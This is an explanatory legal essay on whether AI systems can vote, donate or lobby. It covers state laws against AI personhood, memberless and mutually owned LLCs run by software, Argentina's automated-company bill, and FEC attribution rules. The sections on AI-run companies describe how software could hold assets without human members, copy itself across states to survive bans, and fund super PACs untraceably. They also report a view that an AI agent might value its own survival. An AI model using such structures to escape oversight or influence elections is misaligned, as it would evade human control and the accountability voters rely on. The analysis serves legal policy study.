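Idaho's law came first, months before ChatGPT's release, and AI was not its main subject. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned fellow legislators of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots (Liebman, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, 2026). Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022), AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho". The law also protects the existing status of companies and other organizations.

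The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood ..." eleven categories, including AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects. The prohibition binds courts, legislators and agencies but not private citizens, so it does not apply to someone in Salt Lake City who tells an AI agent to donate $50.

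The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of a person, so a Utah statute that ordered AI systems themselves not to make political donations would seem to give them a legal obligation. Legislators could avoid this problem by addressing the order to the people who build, run or use the systems.

Liebman found that North Dakota's legislators removed a ban on legal personhood for AI from their bill before passing it, leaving a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's laws. The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations. But Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described the law as a ban on AI personhood, and AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts it as one of four such bans.

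Tennessee also uses a definition. "Person" in the Tennessee Code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine". FastDemocracy's record of *HB 849* (2025) shows that the companion bill became law in April 2026, after votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6 on the measure. The sponsors were partly concerned with politics. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts in Wyoming and abroad to run AI systems for public office. Yet a definition like this removes duties as well as rights. A statute that bars any person from giving a candidate more than a certain sum would not apply to software, though it would still apply to a human whose money the software gives away.

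Ohio's House Bill 469 would go much further than any of these laws. According to the text of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, AI systems would be "nonsentient entities" that could not marry, serve as company directors or managers, or own property. The bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has based his case on the religious doctrine that only humans bear God's image. The provisions that matter most here concern money and blame:

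- The law would not recognize an AI system as capable of owning or controlling property, including bank accounts and digital assets. Whatever it earned or managed would belong to "the person responsible" for developing, deploying or operating it.
- The owner or user who directed the system would be responsible for direct or indirect harm that it caused. A developer could also be liable for a defect in the product.
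- Nobody could hold the AI system itself liable.

The first provision would help with the agent that keeps its own cryptocurrency wallet, because the money would legally belong to some person. But the model's developer, the company running it and whoever gave it instructions may all be different, and the bill would need a rule for choosing among them before regulators could name a donor. The second provision would help less, since a donation to a candidate is not obviously a "harm". The bill doesn't mention voting, donations or lobbying.

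The bill may not become law. A House committee held hearings on it in October and November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, but had not reported it out of committee by April 2026. The bill will lapse when the two-year session ends on December 31, 2026, unless both chambers pass it first.

Oklahoma came closer when its House passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) records no further progress after April 21. In June the sponsor told reporters that he would look for ways to revive some of his AI proposals, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. Bills in Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Wisconsin also failed to become law before their sessions ended. Three of those four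 copied Utah's list of eleven categories, which includes weather and astronomical objects.

According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, the enacted laws have little immediate effect because AI systems had no legal rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing such rights later. That would matter a lot if courts were about to let AI systems own property, but it does not restrict today's agents. Muse, for example, needs no legal rights to fill in a donation form with its user's card. The laws also do not address whether AI agents may run a company, which is itself a legal person.

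Personhood is therefore a poor substitute for a rule about political acts. Most foreign citizens have personhood but may not give to American campaigns. AI Frontiers' commentary opposes the personhood laws but suggests that a law that banned only AI voting would deal better with the danger of mass copying. The Regulatory Review points out that none of the state personhood laws has an expiry date. Utah's may not survive in its present form, however. In 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, filed a *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*, which calls the Utah law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

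The table sets out the position in American federal law for each act.

| Act | Who is liable now | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Anyone who knowingly registers with a false name or address | A voter may let an AI system choose every candidate, then cast the ballot herself |
| Donating | The user whose money the agent gives, if the gift is over the limit; a campaign that knowingly accepts an illegal gift | No rule covers who chose the candidate; an AI system with its own wallet is not a "person", so limits and reporting duties may not apply to it |
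| Lobbying | Firms and organizations that have at least one human lobbyist and knowingly fail to register or report | An organization whose letters come from AI agents, with little human work, need not register |

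## Could an AI system take part through a company it runs?

Companies are legal persons, and American ones may fund super PACs. An AI system that controlled a company could therefore spend money on politics without being a legal person itself. The state laws against AI personhood would not prevent this. How far this could go depends on whether company law allows a company with no human in charge, and on who would count as the donor under election law.

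### A company with no members

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out that a program can hold and spend bitcoin without a bank account, so no bank has checked a customer's identity. His example was software that manages a network of vending machines. It could take payments, hire people to restock the machines, check that they had done the work and pay them. But without legal personhood it could not own the machines or sue a supplier who cheated it.

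Bayern's solution was the limited liability company, or LLC, a common American type of company whose owners are called members. A traditional corporation has a structure that the statute largely lays down, with shareholders who elect a board. An LLC runs mostly on its operating agreement, a private contract that its members write and don't have to file with the state. The agreement can provide that the company will do whatever a particular program decides. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern's later defence of the idea, sets out four steps:

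1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as the program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment the program runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The program still has no rights of its own, but the company can own property, sign contracts and sue. No human inside the company can overrule the program, though outsiders can sue the company and the state can regulate or dissolve it. Bayern thinks quite simple software could run such a company, as long as it could get a lawyer when somebody sued, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. He limits his claim to ordinary business capacities and treats constitutional rights, such as free speech, as a separate matter.

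### Would a state dissolve it?

The fourth step is the disputed one. Under the Uniform Law Commission's model LLC statute for the states, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement doesn't provide otherwise. Virginia's statute sets no time limit. A dissolved company also continues to exist until it settles its affairs. That can take years, and the company can hold property and go to court in the meantime.

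Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, argues in a series of replies to Bayern that courts would not allow any of this. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so he thinks a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. He also thinks judges would find it absurd to interpret a business statute as giving software control of a company. Bayern answers that a definition does not override the sections that govern when a company dissolves, and that several statutes expressly allow an LLC to exist without members for a time. Lawyers use these provisions to form "shelf" companies for later clients.

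Bayern also asks what a court would do about such a company once it had been trading for a while. In his example, a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot is behind the company and sue. Dissolving the LLC would not settle who should get the house, and it is hard to say how the neighbours have been wronged. The argument is good for a house purchase but weaker for political donations, because voters have a recognized interest in knowing who pays for campaigns, and a judge could see that as a reason to look for a human being. No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind.

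Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, also doubts that an LLC can stay without members for long. But in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) he accepts another of Bayern's techniques that avoids this problem. The founder registers two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has one member, as the statutes require, but no human members.

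LoPucki extends the technique to corporations. Bayern had thought this impossible because a corporation's board must consist of human beings, but Delaware's statute lets a corporation's founding document provide for another form of management. To test this, LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate states that it has no board and is managed by a company called BA 230 LLC. Delaware accepted the filing, which is good evidence of what a registry will allow, though a judge might read the statute differently if someone challenged the company.

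If courts rejected all of these structures, a founder could still make the human members powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to consent to any change. Twenty of them accept a further payment to always vote no, so at most 980 can ever agree. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asked whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

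LoPucki thinks nobody should experiment with companies like these, but he doubts that the law can prevent them. He expects them to be more ruthless and harder to deter than companies with human managers, and he lists campaign spending among the rights they would gain. A rich founder could also leave a fortune to one, with instructions to keep promoting the founder's political views. The authorities might not notice, because most states don't ask who controls the companies they register. A 2021 federal law required most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

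LoPucki also argues that these companies could escape a ban by moving or copying themselves, since a company formed in one state can do business in the others. Suppose ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban them. A company that copies itself into all ten would, on average, survive in one. If the ten decide independently, the chance that at least one copy survives is about 65%. This makes it difficult to abolish such companies through state law. Congress could still ban their donations to federal campaigns without the agreement of Delaware or Wyoming, because federal election law covers every company that gives to those campaigns, wherever it is registered.

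Wyoming has gone furthest in adapting company law to software. In 2021 it adopted rules for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which run partly through code on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and often let holders of digital tokens vote on decisions. According to the law firm Dilendorf's *Forming and operating a Wyoming DAO LLC* (2021), a DAO LLC is an LLC whose articles state that it is a DAO, and the state's ordinary LLC law covers anything the DAO rules don't. Under that law, when an LLC loses its last member, the former member or their legal representative has 90 days to name a new one. Wyoming therefore lets code do much of the work of managing a company, but its DAO rules don't settle the argument between Bayern and Scherer.

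### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants the law to permit explicitly what Bayern would do with a contract. On May 29, 2026, it sent Congress a bill to replace the 1972 general companies law. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reported that the bill had reached the national Senate by June 1. *Resolución Nº 14*, from the provincial senate of Corrientes, lists the bill's national Senate file number as PE-193/26.

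Harari attacked, and President Milei defended, the plan in the Senate bill. Two other proposals are easy to confuse with it. Super RIGI is a separate package of incentives for large AI data centres. Another bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, on the Chamber of Deputies website, also covers automated companies but amends the existing law.

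That bill would let a company of any ordinary type do business through algorithms or AI agents, with no employees, if it put the word "Automated" in its name, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill would also create a separate type of company for DAOs. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) goes further, reporting that human shareholders would be optional. Many companies already have no employees, but a company with no human owners anywhere behind it would be new. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that current Argentine law does not provide for a company without people or legal persons represented by people.

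The DAO type would still involve several humans, even though it sounds the most autonomous. Its administrators must be humans named in the public register, and its members must identify themselves before acquiring a share. Where money-laundering rules apply, one of its representatives must also serve as compliance officer.

None of these people would normally have to pay the company's debts. The promoter, who signs the founding document, is personally liable for obligations from the period of formation. The Next Web stresses that this liability is unlimited, but it ends once the company is properly registered and takes over those obligations. After that, creditors can claim only against the company's assets, including for damage that its code causes. An administrator is liable for fraud, abuse of power or breaking the law or the company's rules, much as a director of an ordinary company would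 be.

On June 9, Diario Judicial raised the question of how a court could attribute an intention to a company that no human operates. For political money, this is the more important problem. Argentina has let companies give to election campaigns since 2019, within limits, so an automated company could presumably do the same unless Congress excluded it. A party treasurer would see the word "Automated" on the transfer but might not learn who, if anyone, had chosen the party.

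Milei says that legal status would make AI-run companies easier to regulate. According to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he argued in his reply to Harari that such organizations could appear whether or not the law recognized them, but that if they had a legal form, the authorities could monitor them, fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He answered the objection that software cannot go to prison by saying that companies can't either. He also argued that an AI agent that valued its survival or its resources would fear liquidation, and that it might be more cautious than a human manager because it could calculate the consequences better.

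The first half of Milei's argument is stronger. Bayern and LoPucki both give reasons to think that software can already run an American company without anyone noticing, and a public label would improve on that. It would also suit a bright-line rule, since a legislature could forbid parties to take money from any company with "Automated" in its name. But the label would cover only companies that admitted to being automated, and a company that wanted to donate would have a reason not to admit it. Milei's point about deterrence depends on the agent valuing its own survival. LoPucki expects such a system to value survival only as a means to the goal its founder gave it. If copies of the system in other countries can pursue the same goal, liquidating one company may do little to deter it.

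The bill has also met opposition that has little to do with AI. The Corrientes resolution expresses concern about provincial autonomy and lists six articles of the bill. The bill stalled in the Senate after arriving in June. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the governing party revived the committee debate on August 11 despite criticism of deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger's proposals. It is unclear how far the bill had got by December 2026.

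### A $2 million gift

Suppose an AI system runs Quill LLC, an American company that sells software services. Quill makes a profit of $10 million in a year and gives $2 million to a super PAC that supports candidates for Congress. Unlike an AI system with its own wallet, Quill is a "person" under federal campaign law. Its operating agreement makes the AI system's decision the company's decision, so Quill is legally the donor.

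Quill first needs somewhere to keep the money. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify a person with significant responsibility for running a company when it first opens an account. Quill could hire a manager to be that person, or keep its earnings in cryptocurrency. If it has chosen to pay tax as a corporation, it owes 21% in federal tax, or $2.1 million, and cannot deduct the political donation. Before state taxes, it would have $5.9 million left after the donation.

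Quill could not give $2 million to a candidate. The FEC's guide *Partnership and LLC contributions* explains that the agency treats an LLC as a corporation or a partnership, depending mainly on its tax status. Corporations may not give to candidates, and partnerships may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election. Neither limit applies to super PACs, so Quill could give one the full $2 million.

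The FEC then has to decide whose gift it is. Its rule, in the federal regulations under *Contributions by persons other than multicandidate political committees*, attributes gifts from some LLCs to their members, but not gifts from others. The table applies the rule to different versions of Quill.

| Quill's members | Tax status | Whose gift it is |
|---|---|---|
| One human | No choice made | The human's, for $2 million |
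| Two humans who share profits 60–40 | Partnership | Quill's, and also the members', for $1.2 million and $800,000 |
| 1,000 humans with equal shares | Partnership | Quill's, and also the members', for $2,000 each |
| Any number of humans | Corporation | Quill's alone |
| One other LLC, whose only member is Quill | No choice made | Quill's and the other LLC's, whose only member is Quill |
| None | No choice made | Quill's, with no partners to share it |

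The rule does not mention LLCs without members. The FEC's 1998 Federal Register notice describes LLCs as businesses in which all members have limited liability, so the FEC evidently assumed that every LLC has members. If Quill has not chosen a tax classification, the rule treats it as a partnership and divides its gift among its partners, but Quill has none. The two LLCs that own each other raise a similar problem, because tracing the ownership of one leads only to the other.

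An LLC in either position must still tell the super PAC how to attribute the gift. In 2022 four FEC commissioners stated that the attribution rules cover gifts to super PACs too, according to LobbyComply Blog. In September 2024 four commissioners explained how they would enforce those rules. They would ordinarily pursue an LLC that gave wrong information or none, unless it supplied the information within 30 days. They would dismiss a complaint against a super PAC that had made its best efforts to find out. The FEC has since published a sample form for requesting the information, in *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025). Quill could truthfully reply that it had no members, but it is not clear whether the commissioners would accept that answer or fine the company for giving it.

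The founder can avoid this risk by choosing corporate tax treatment for Quill before withdrawing. Under the tax regulations, a later change in the number of members does not undo that choice. The FEC would then treat Quill as a corporation and would not attribute its gift to anyone else.

The remaining obstacle is the ban on straw donors. According to the 2024 statement, the FEC could pursue a corporate LLC that someone used to hide the true contributor. If the founder had paid $2 million into Quill a week before the donation, the founder would look like that contributor. But Quill earned its money by selling services, and the law firm Wiley notes in *Court Upholds FEC Treatment of LLC Contributions* that the FEC's precedents treat money in a corporation's account as the corporation's own. Quill would therefore be giving its own money in its own name. It would also be hard to treat the AI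 system as the hidden donor, because the statute forbids giving in the name of another "person" and the system is not one.

So for political money, a company's tax treatment matters more than the argument about members. A company with an ordinary human owner can also choose to be taxed as a corporation, and the owner's name would stay off the super PAC's report even if software chose the candidates. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but humans own, so that every action traces back to a human owner. The benefit for election law would be limited, because the FEC would also have to attribute gifts from LLCs taxed as corporations to their owners, which it has rejected, according to Wiley. Even then, the owner might have had no part in the decision, like the Ohio user who found out about her $50 the next morning.

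No company without a human in charge is known to have made a political donation. This is weak evidence that none has, because a super PAC's report lists a corporate donor's name and address and the donation's date and amount, but not who or what runs the company.

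## What do the rules on corporate political spending show?

Congress banned company gifts to candidates in 1907 and later banned company spending on independent advertisements too. These laws offer the longest record of how a ban on one kind of donor works in practice. The ban on gifts still stands, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban on independent spending in 2010, and a great deal of money has since been spent that way.

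### The ban on contributions

In 1905 investigators in New York found that life insurance companies had used policyholders' money to support Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign. The scandal helped produce the Tillman Act of 1907, which banned corporate contributions to federal campaigns. This bright-line rule is very clear because the FEC needs to know only that the donor is a corporation, not who chose the candidate or what the company hoped to get in return. The ban would cover Quill, the AI-run company, if it chose to pay tax as a corporation, and nobody would have to prove that software ran it.

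Companies broke the rule. For decades no agency was responsible for enforcing it, and an executive could make the gift personally and recover the money as a bonus. In 1973 American Airlines admitted giving $55,000 of company money to Richard Nixon's re-election campaign, and it paid a $5,000 fine. Congress created the Federal Election Commission (FEC) the following year.

The law also lets companies support candidates through a political action committee, or PAC. A corporation may pay the PAC's running costs, but the money given to candidates must come from voluntary contributions by its managers and shareholders. The PAC can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Quill has no managers or members, so it would have nobody to ask for contributions.

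### Citizens United

Congress extended the ban to independent expenditures in 1947, and that extension lasted until *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on cable television during the 2008 primaries. A 2002 law forbade corporations to pay for such broadcasts in the 30 days before a primary. The Supreme Court struck down that rule by five votes to four, along with the whole ban on independent spending by corporations.

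The majority's first argument was about corruption. Since 1976 the Court had let Congress limit contributions because a candidate might repay a large gift with a favour. Someone who buys advertisements without consulting the candidate has made no such bargain, and the candidate may not want the help. The majority concluded that independent spending does not corrupt or appear to corrupt, even when the spender is a company. It also defined corruption as exchanging money for favours, so a donor's greater influence or access was not enough to justify a ban. *Hawaii’s New Law on Corporate Donations Is a Model for US States* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by three Hawaii lawyers including a former chief justice of the state, calls the majority's assumption naive at the time and plainly wrong now.

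The second argument was about the speaker's identity. The majority held that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, replied that the law treats speakers differently all the time. He remarked that, on the majority's logic, denying corporations the vote might violate the First Amendment. The majority did not decide whether Congress could restrict foreign spending, but courts later allowed such restrictions in *Bluman v. FEC*.

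The identity argument is a serious obstacle to any American ban that covers AI-run companies. But the majority in *Citizens United* also expected that disclosure would inform voters and that shareholders would object if managers misused a company's money. CREW's *The problems Citizens United created support Hawaii’s innovative solution*, a brief from an anti-corruption group, argues that these safeguards have failed. Shareholder objection could not work at all in a company without members, because it has no shareholders.

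Two months after the decision, a federal appeals court reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to groups that only spend independently. The court struck down limits on those gifts, which led to super PACs. Outside groups other than parties spent about $340 million on the 2008 federal elections and about $4.5 billion on the 2024 elections. The rulings don't explain all of that growth, and much super PAC money comes from rich individuals. Still, a super PAC may support a single senator, so a company can pay to help re-elect a senator even though it may not contribute to the senator's campaign. A rule that barred AI systems from making contributions but not from buying advertisements would encourage the same workaround.

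### Withholding the power to spend

Hawaii and Montana have now tried to close both routes at once. The idea comes from Tom Moore, a former FEC lawyer now at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Moore argues in *Transparent Election Initiative* that every campaign finance case the Supreme Court has decided involved a company that already had the power to spend on politics and claimed a right to use it. But companies have only the powers that state law gives them, and every state can still change those powers. A state could therefore stop granting the power to spend on elections without regulating speech.

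Governor Josh Green of Hawaii signed the first such law, Senate Bill 2471 (now Act 11), on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027. Nine Republicans in the state House voted for it and one voted against, according to Ballotpedia. Montana's voters approved Initiative 194 on November 3 by 65% to 34%, with nearly all votes counted, according to Mabie's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026). The initiative takes effect on January 1, 2027. By May, similar bills had failed to advance in 13 of the 14 states that introduced them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Political Dark Money Limits Clear Hurdles in Hawaii, Montana* (2026).

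Neither law mentions AI, so whether either would cover Quill depends on its definitions. The Montana Secretary of State's *Ballot Language for Initiative No. 194 (I-194)* defines an artificial person as an entity "whose existence, legal status, or limited liability shield" comes from Montana law. The definition also includes companies from elsewhere that do business or hold property in the state. If an outside company pays for political activity in Montana, even indirectly, the law treats that payment as doing business there. The ballot summary lists trusts, partnerships, nonprofits and trade associations among the organizations covered.

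The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) defines "artificial-person powers" as an individual's powers to do whatever a lawful business needs, except any power to engage in election or ballot-issue activity. Despite its title, it does not define "artificial person". It writes the limit on election and ballot-issue activity into the state's separate laws on corporations, LLCs, limited partnerships, cooperatives, credit unions and several other types of organization.

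Quill is an LLC, so both laws would cover it. Nobody would have to decide whether a human or a model had chosen the candidates, or whether an LLC needs members. Montana's law would also void any clause in an operating agreement that purports to give the company the power to spend on politics, including one in which a founder instructs the software to keep funding a party after his death.

The penalties suit an AI-run company less well. In Montana, a company that breaks the rule forfeits its charter privileges, above all limited liability, which protects owners from the company's debts. An ordinary owner would fear that loss, but Quill has no owners, so nobody would become liable for its debts. If Quill were formed in Wyoming, it would also keep the privileges Wyoming gave it, because the forfeiture applies only to those Montana grants. Montana's attorney general could still sue to make Quill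 give up a sum equal to what it had spent. In Hawaii, officials could suspend a company, revoke its charter or dissolve it. Those penalties are heavier for software that needs a company to do business, unless it could easily move to another one.

Both laws also leave some political activity by AI systems alone:

- An AI system that spends from its own cryptocurrency wallet, with no company, owes no legal status to the state. It is not an artificial person under Montana's definition, and it belongs to none of the types of organization in Hawaii's law.
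- Political committees may still spend on elections. If people funded a committee and AI agents chose its candidates and wrote its advertisements, neither law would object.
- Neither law restricts lobbying, so Quill could still hire a firm to press for a bill.

And the Ohio user's $50 would be legal in either state, because the laws exempt individuals who spend their own money.

### The case against Hawaii and Montana

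The Montana Republican Party and several conservative nonprofits sued to overturn the Montana initiative 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result. They cite *Citizens United* eleven times in their complaint and argue that the initiative is vague. Winger (2026) explains in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative* that the party, which is not a corporation, says the law would harm it because it often benefits from companies' independent spending.

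The Grassroot Institute, a think tank, sued Hawaii over Act 11 in June, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued in September. One judge is hearing both cases and had ruled in neither by November 13, according to Wing (2026), in *Act 11 lawsuit tracker*, published by a group that supports the law. The American Civil Liberties Union has also sided with the groups suing the state, according to Silvert (2026), who announced in *The ACLU Didn’t Need To Join This Fight* that he was leaving the organization for that reason.

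Opponents' simplest objection is that the laws do exactly what *Citizens United* forbids under another name. Reason's *Hawaii's end run around ‘Citizens United’ faces a First Amendment roadblock* (2026) describes Hawaii as reclassifying speech as a "power" the state can take back. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026) makes the related point that officials may not choose who takes part in public debate. The Supreme Court has shown little patience with attempts to avoid the decision. In 2012 it struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate political spending without hearing argument.

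A more technical objection relies on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which bars a government from making people give up one right to enjoy another. Ilya Shapiro, a constitutional scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Dark Money Critics Wield Corporate Law Against Citizens United* (2026), argues that the plan makes people surrender free speech to form a company. Moore answers that people surrender nothing, because a company's owners can still spend their own money on politics. The Court may not accept this answer. In *Citizens United*, the government pointed out that a company could speak through its PAC, and the majority replied that a PAC is a separate association and that the company itself was still silenced.

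Moore's argument has some good legal support. Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Bloomberg that states kept tight limits on corporate powers until the early twentieth century, and that nobody thought those limits improper. Daniel Greenwood of Hofstra University added that a ruling against Montana would cast doubt on the laws in which every state reserves the right to amend corporate powers. In April 2026 Montana's supreme court accepted that changing a corporation's powers differs from changing its rights, but it was deciding only whether the initiative dealt with a single subject, and it left the constitutional questions for later.

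Moore's theory is too broad. He relies on an 1882 decision that a legislature need not give a reason for withdrawing a corporate power. Most newspapers belong to companies, so if a state can withhold the power to spend on elections without giving a reason, it can presumably withhold the power to print an endorsement too. Hawaii and Montana both exempt news and commentary, but under Moore's theory either state could withdraw that exemption. A court that wanted to protect newspapers would have to find some limit to the theory, and that limit might also protect other companies.

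Hawaii's attorney general, Anne Lopez, warned legislators that applying the law to out-of-state companies might violate the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits how far a state may burden business from elsewhere. Greenwood thinks such a law has its best chance if it clearly regulates the state's own corporations. But Hawaii's legislators provided that the entire Act becomes invalid if a final judgment limits its reach over outside companies in any respect. The Chamber is an outside organization, so a ruling that exempts only the Chamber could end the law for everyone. Montana's initiative instead keeps any parts and applications that courts don't strike down.

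Both laws also depend on officials who may not want them. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is supposed to enforce Initiative 194 but will not defend it because he thinks it infringes free speech (O'Neil, 2026, *Knudsen won't defend I-194's constitutionality*). The initiative's sponsors have asked to defend it in his place (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Lopez's office has defended Hawaii's law despite her warnings, but her term ends on December 7. Fukumoto (2026), in *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?*, urged state senators to ask her proposed successor where he stands on the law.

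Moore's approach would be easier to defend for a kind of legal entity that does not exist yet. American companies have had broad powers for over a century, and their owners have come to rely on those powers. A legislature that created a special form for AI-run companies, as Argentina's government proposes, could leave out the power to spend on politics without taking it from any existing company. It would have to prevent founders from getting that power by registering an ordinary LLC.

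### Brazil's outright ban

Brazil reached a similar result without relying on a theory of corporate powers. In September 2015 its Supreme Federal Court held, by eight votes to three, that company donations to parties and candidates were unconstitutional. The majority's reasoning was almost the opposite of that in *Citizens United*. It said that companies are not citizens and so have no political rights to protect, and that their money gave some citizens far more influence than others. Only individuals may now donate, so a Brazilian treasurer would have to refuse money from an AI-run company, as from any other company.

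Companies had supplied more than two-thirds of declared campaign money in 2014, and public money replaced much of it after the change. Congress set up a public fund of 1.7 billion reais for the 2018 elections and raised it to about 4.9 billion by 2022, which strengthened the party leaders who distribute it. Rich candidates also gained an advantage because they could pay for their own campaigns.

Some companies may have kept donating under other people's names. During Brazil's 2016 local elections, the first under the ban, auditors flagged donations from thousands of welfare recipients and from people listed as dead in official records. Those are typical signs of straw donors, though they don't show who supplied the money. Brazil also introduced new spending caps at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the ban caused.

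### Government contractors

American courts have been more willing to accept limits on political spending by companies that sell to the government than by other companies. Bob Bauer, who was White House counsel under Barack Obama, wants to restrict political spending by AI companies on that basis. Congress banned political contributions by federal contractors in 1940. A Senate sponsor said at the time that money from people who profit from government contracts was the greatest source of corruption in American politics. The ban covers contributions to parties, committees and candidates, or "to any person for any political purpose", and the regulations extend it to expenditures. But in *The Politics of AI*, Bauer (2026) considers it a prohibition "largely in name only".

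Federal law bans contractors from making political contributions, but a corporation with federal contracts may still set up a PAC, and its executives may give their own money. The ban also applies only to the company that holds the contract. In 2012 Chevron Corporation gave $2.5 million to a super PAC, and the FEC dismissed a complaint because the contracts belonged to a subsidiary. Penalties are small even for clear violations. In 2017 the FEC fined Suffolk Construction, a Boston builder with federal contracts, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton.

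Bauer argues that Congress could make the ban much stronger, and he calls the prospect of the Supreme Court upholding a well-written version "reasonably good". The rule would cover OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because they sell services to the government, not because of what they say. His best precedent is *Wagner v. FEC* (2015), in which all eleven judges of a federal appeals court upheld the ban on contributions by individual contractors, stressing the danger that officials would trade contracts for donations. But the plaintiffs had not challenged the ban on independent spending, and after *Citizens United* a court might hesitate to extend the reasoning that far.

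To make much difference, a new law would have to cover parent companies and subsidiaries, and probably senior executives. A rule for firms that sell municipal bonds offers a precedent for including staff. Since 1994, it has barred these firms from a city's business for two years if certain employees give more than a small sum to the city's officials. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1995. But it concerns contributions to officials who can award business, and much of the AI industry's money goes to groups that spend independently.

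The contractor ban has the same advantage as the 1907 ban when applied to an AI-run company, because contracts are public and easy to check. If Quill sold $100,000 of software to the Department of Agriculture, its $2 million gift to a super PAC would be illegal while the contract lasted. Under the present rules, Quill could avoid the ban by having a sister company hold the contract.

### The AI industry's own money

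AI companies and their backers spend far more on politics than any AI system is known to have given. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), published on September 29, puts the total at over $180 million ahead of the midterm elections. The money came from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from individuals such as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It went to super PACs linked to the industry and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Bauer cites a separate estimate by *Forbes* that ten AI executives who attended a White House meeting had given $145 million in connection with the midterms. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

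The donors do not all want the same laws. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman helped fund, opposes strict state rules on AI. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter limits on political money, objects to the spending on both sides. In its view, a few very rich donors are drowning out everyone else, much as the cryptocurrency industry did before them. It recommends fuller disclosure, stricter rules to keep outside groups independent of candidates, and ultimately an end to unlimited spending by companies and billionaires.

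A ban on political activity by AI systems would not affect any of this money, because people decided to give it. The table shows how the rules would differ for four kinds of spending.

| Rule | An AI developer gives to a super PAC | Its chief executive gives personal money to a super PAC | An AI-run company gives to a super PAC | An AI system buys advertisements from its own wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
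| 1907 ban on contributions | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| Federal contractor ban | Banned if the developer itself holds a federal contract | Allowed | Banned if the company itself holds a federal contract | Not covered |
| Hawaii and Montana laws, for elections they cover | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Not covered |
| Ban on AI systems acting on their own account | Allowed | Allowed | Banned only if the rule also covers companies | Banned |

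Critics can therefore call a ban on AI systems a distraction. A candidate could promise never to accept money from an AI system while taking millions from Leading the Future. AI companies might even welcome the ban, because it would not restrict their own spending and would let legislators say that they had dealt with AI money. Laws like Hawaii's would do more to limit existing spending, but they would not cover spending from personal fortunes, and courts may strike them down.

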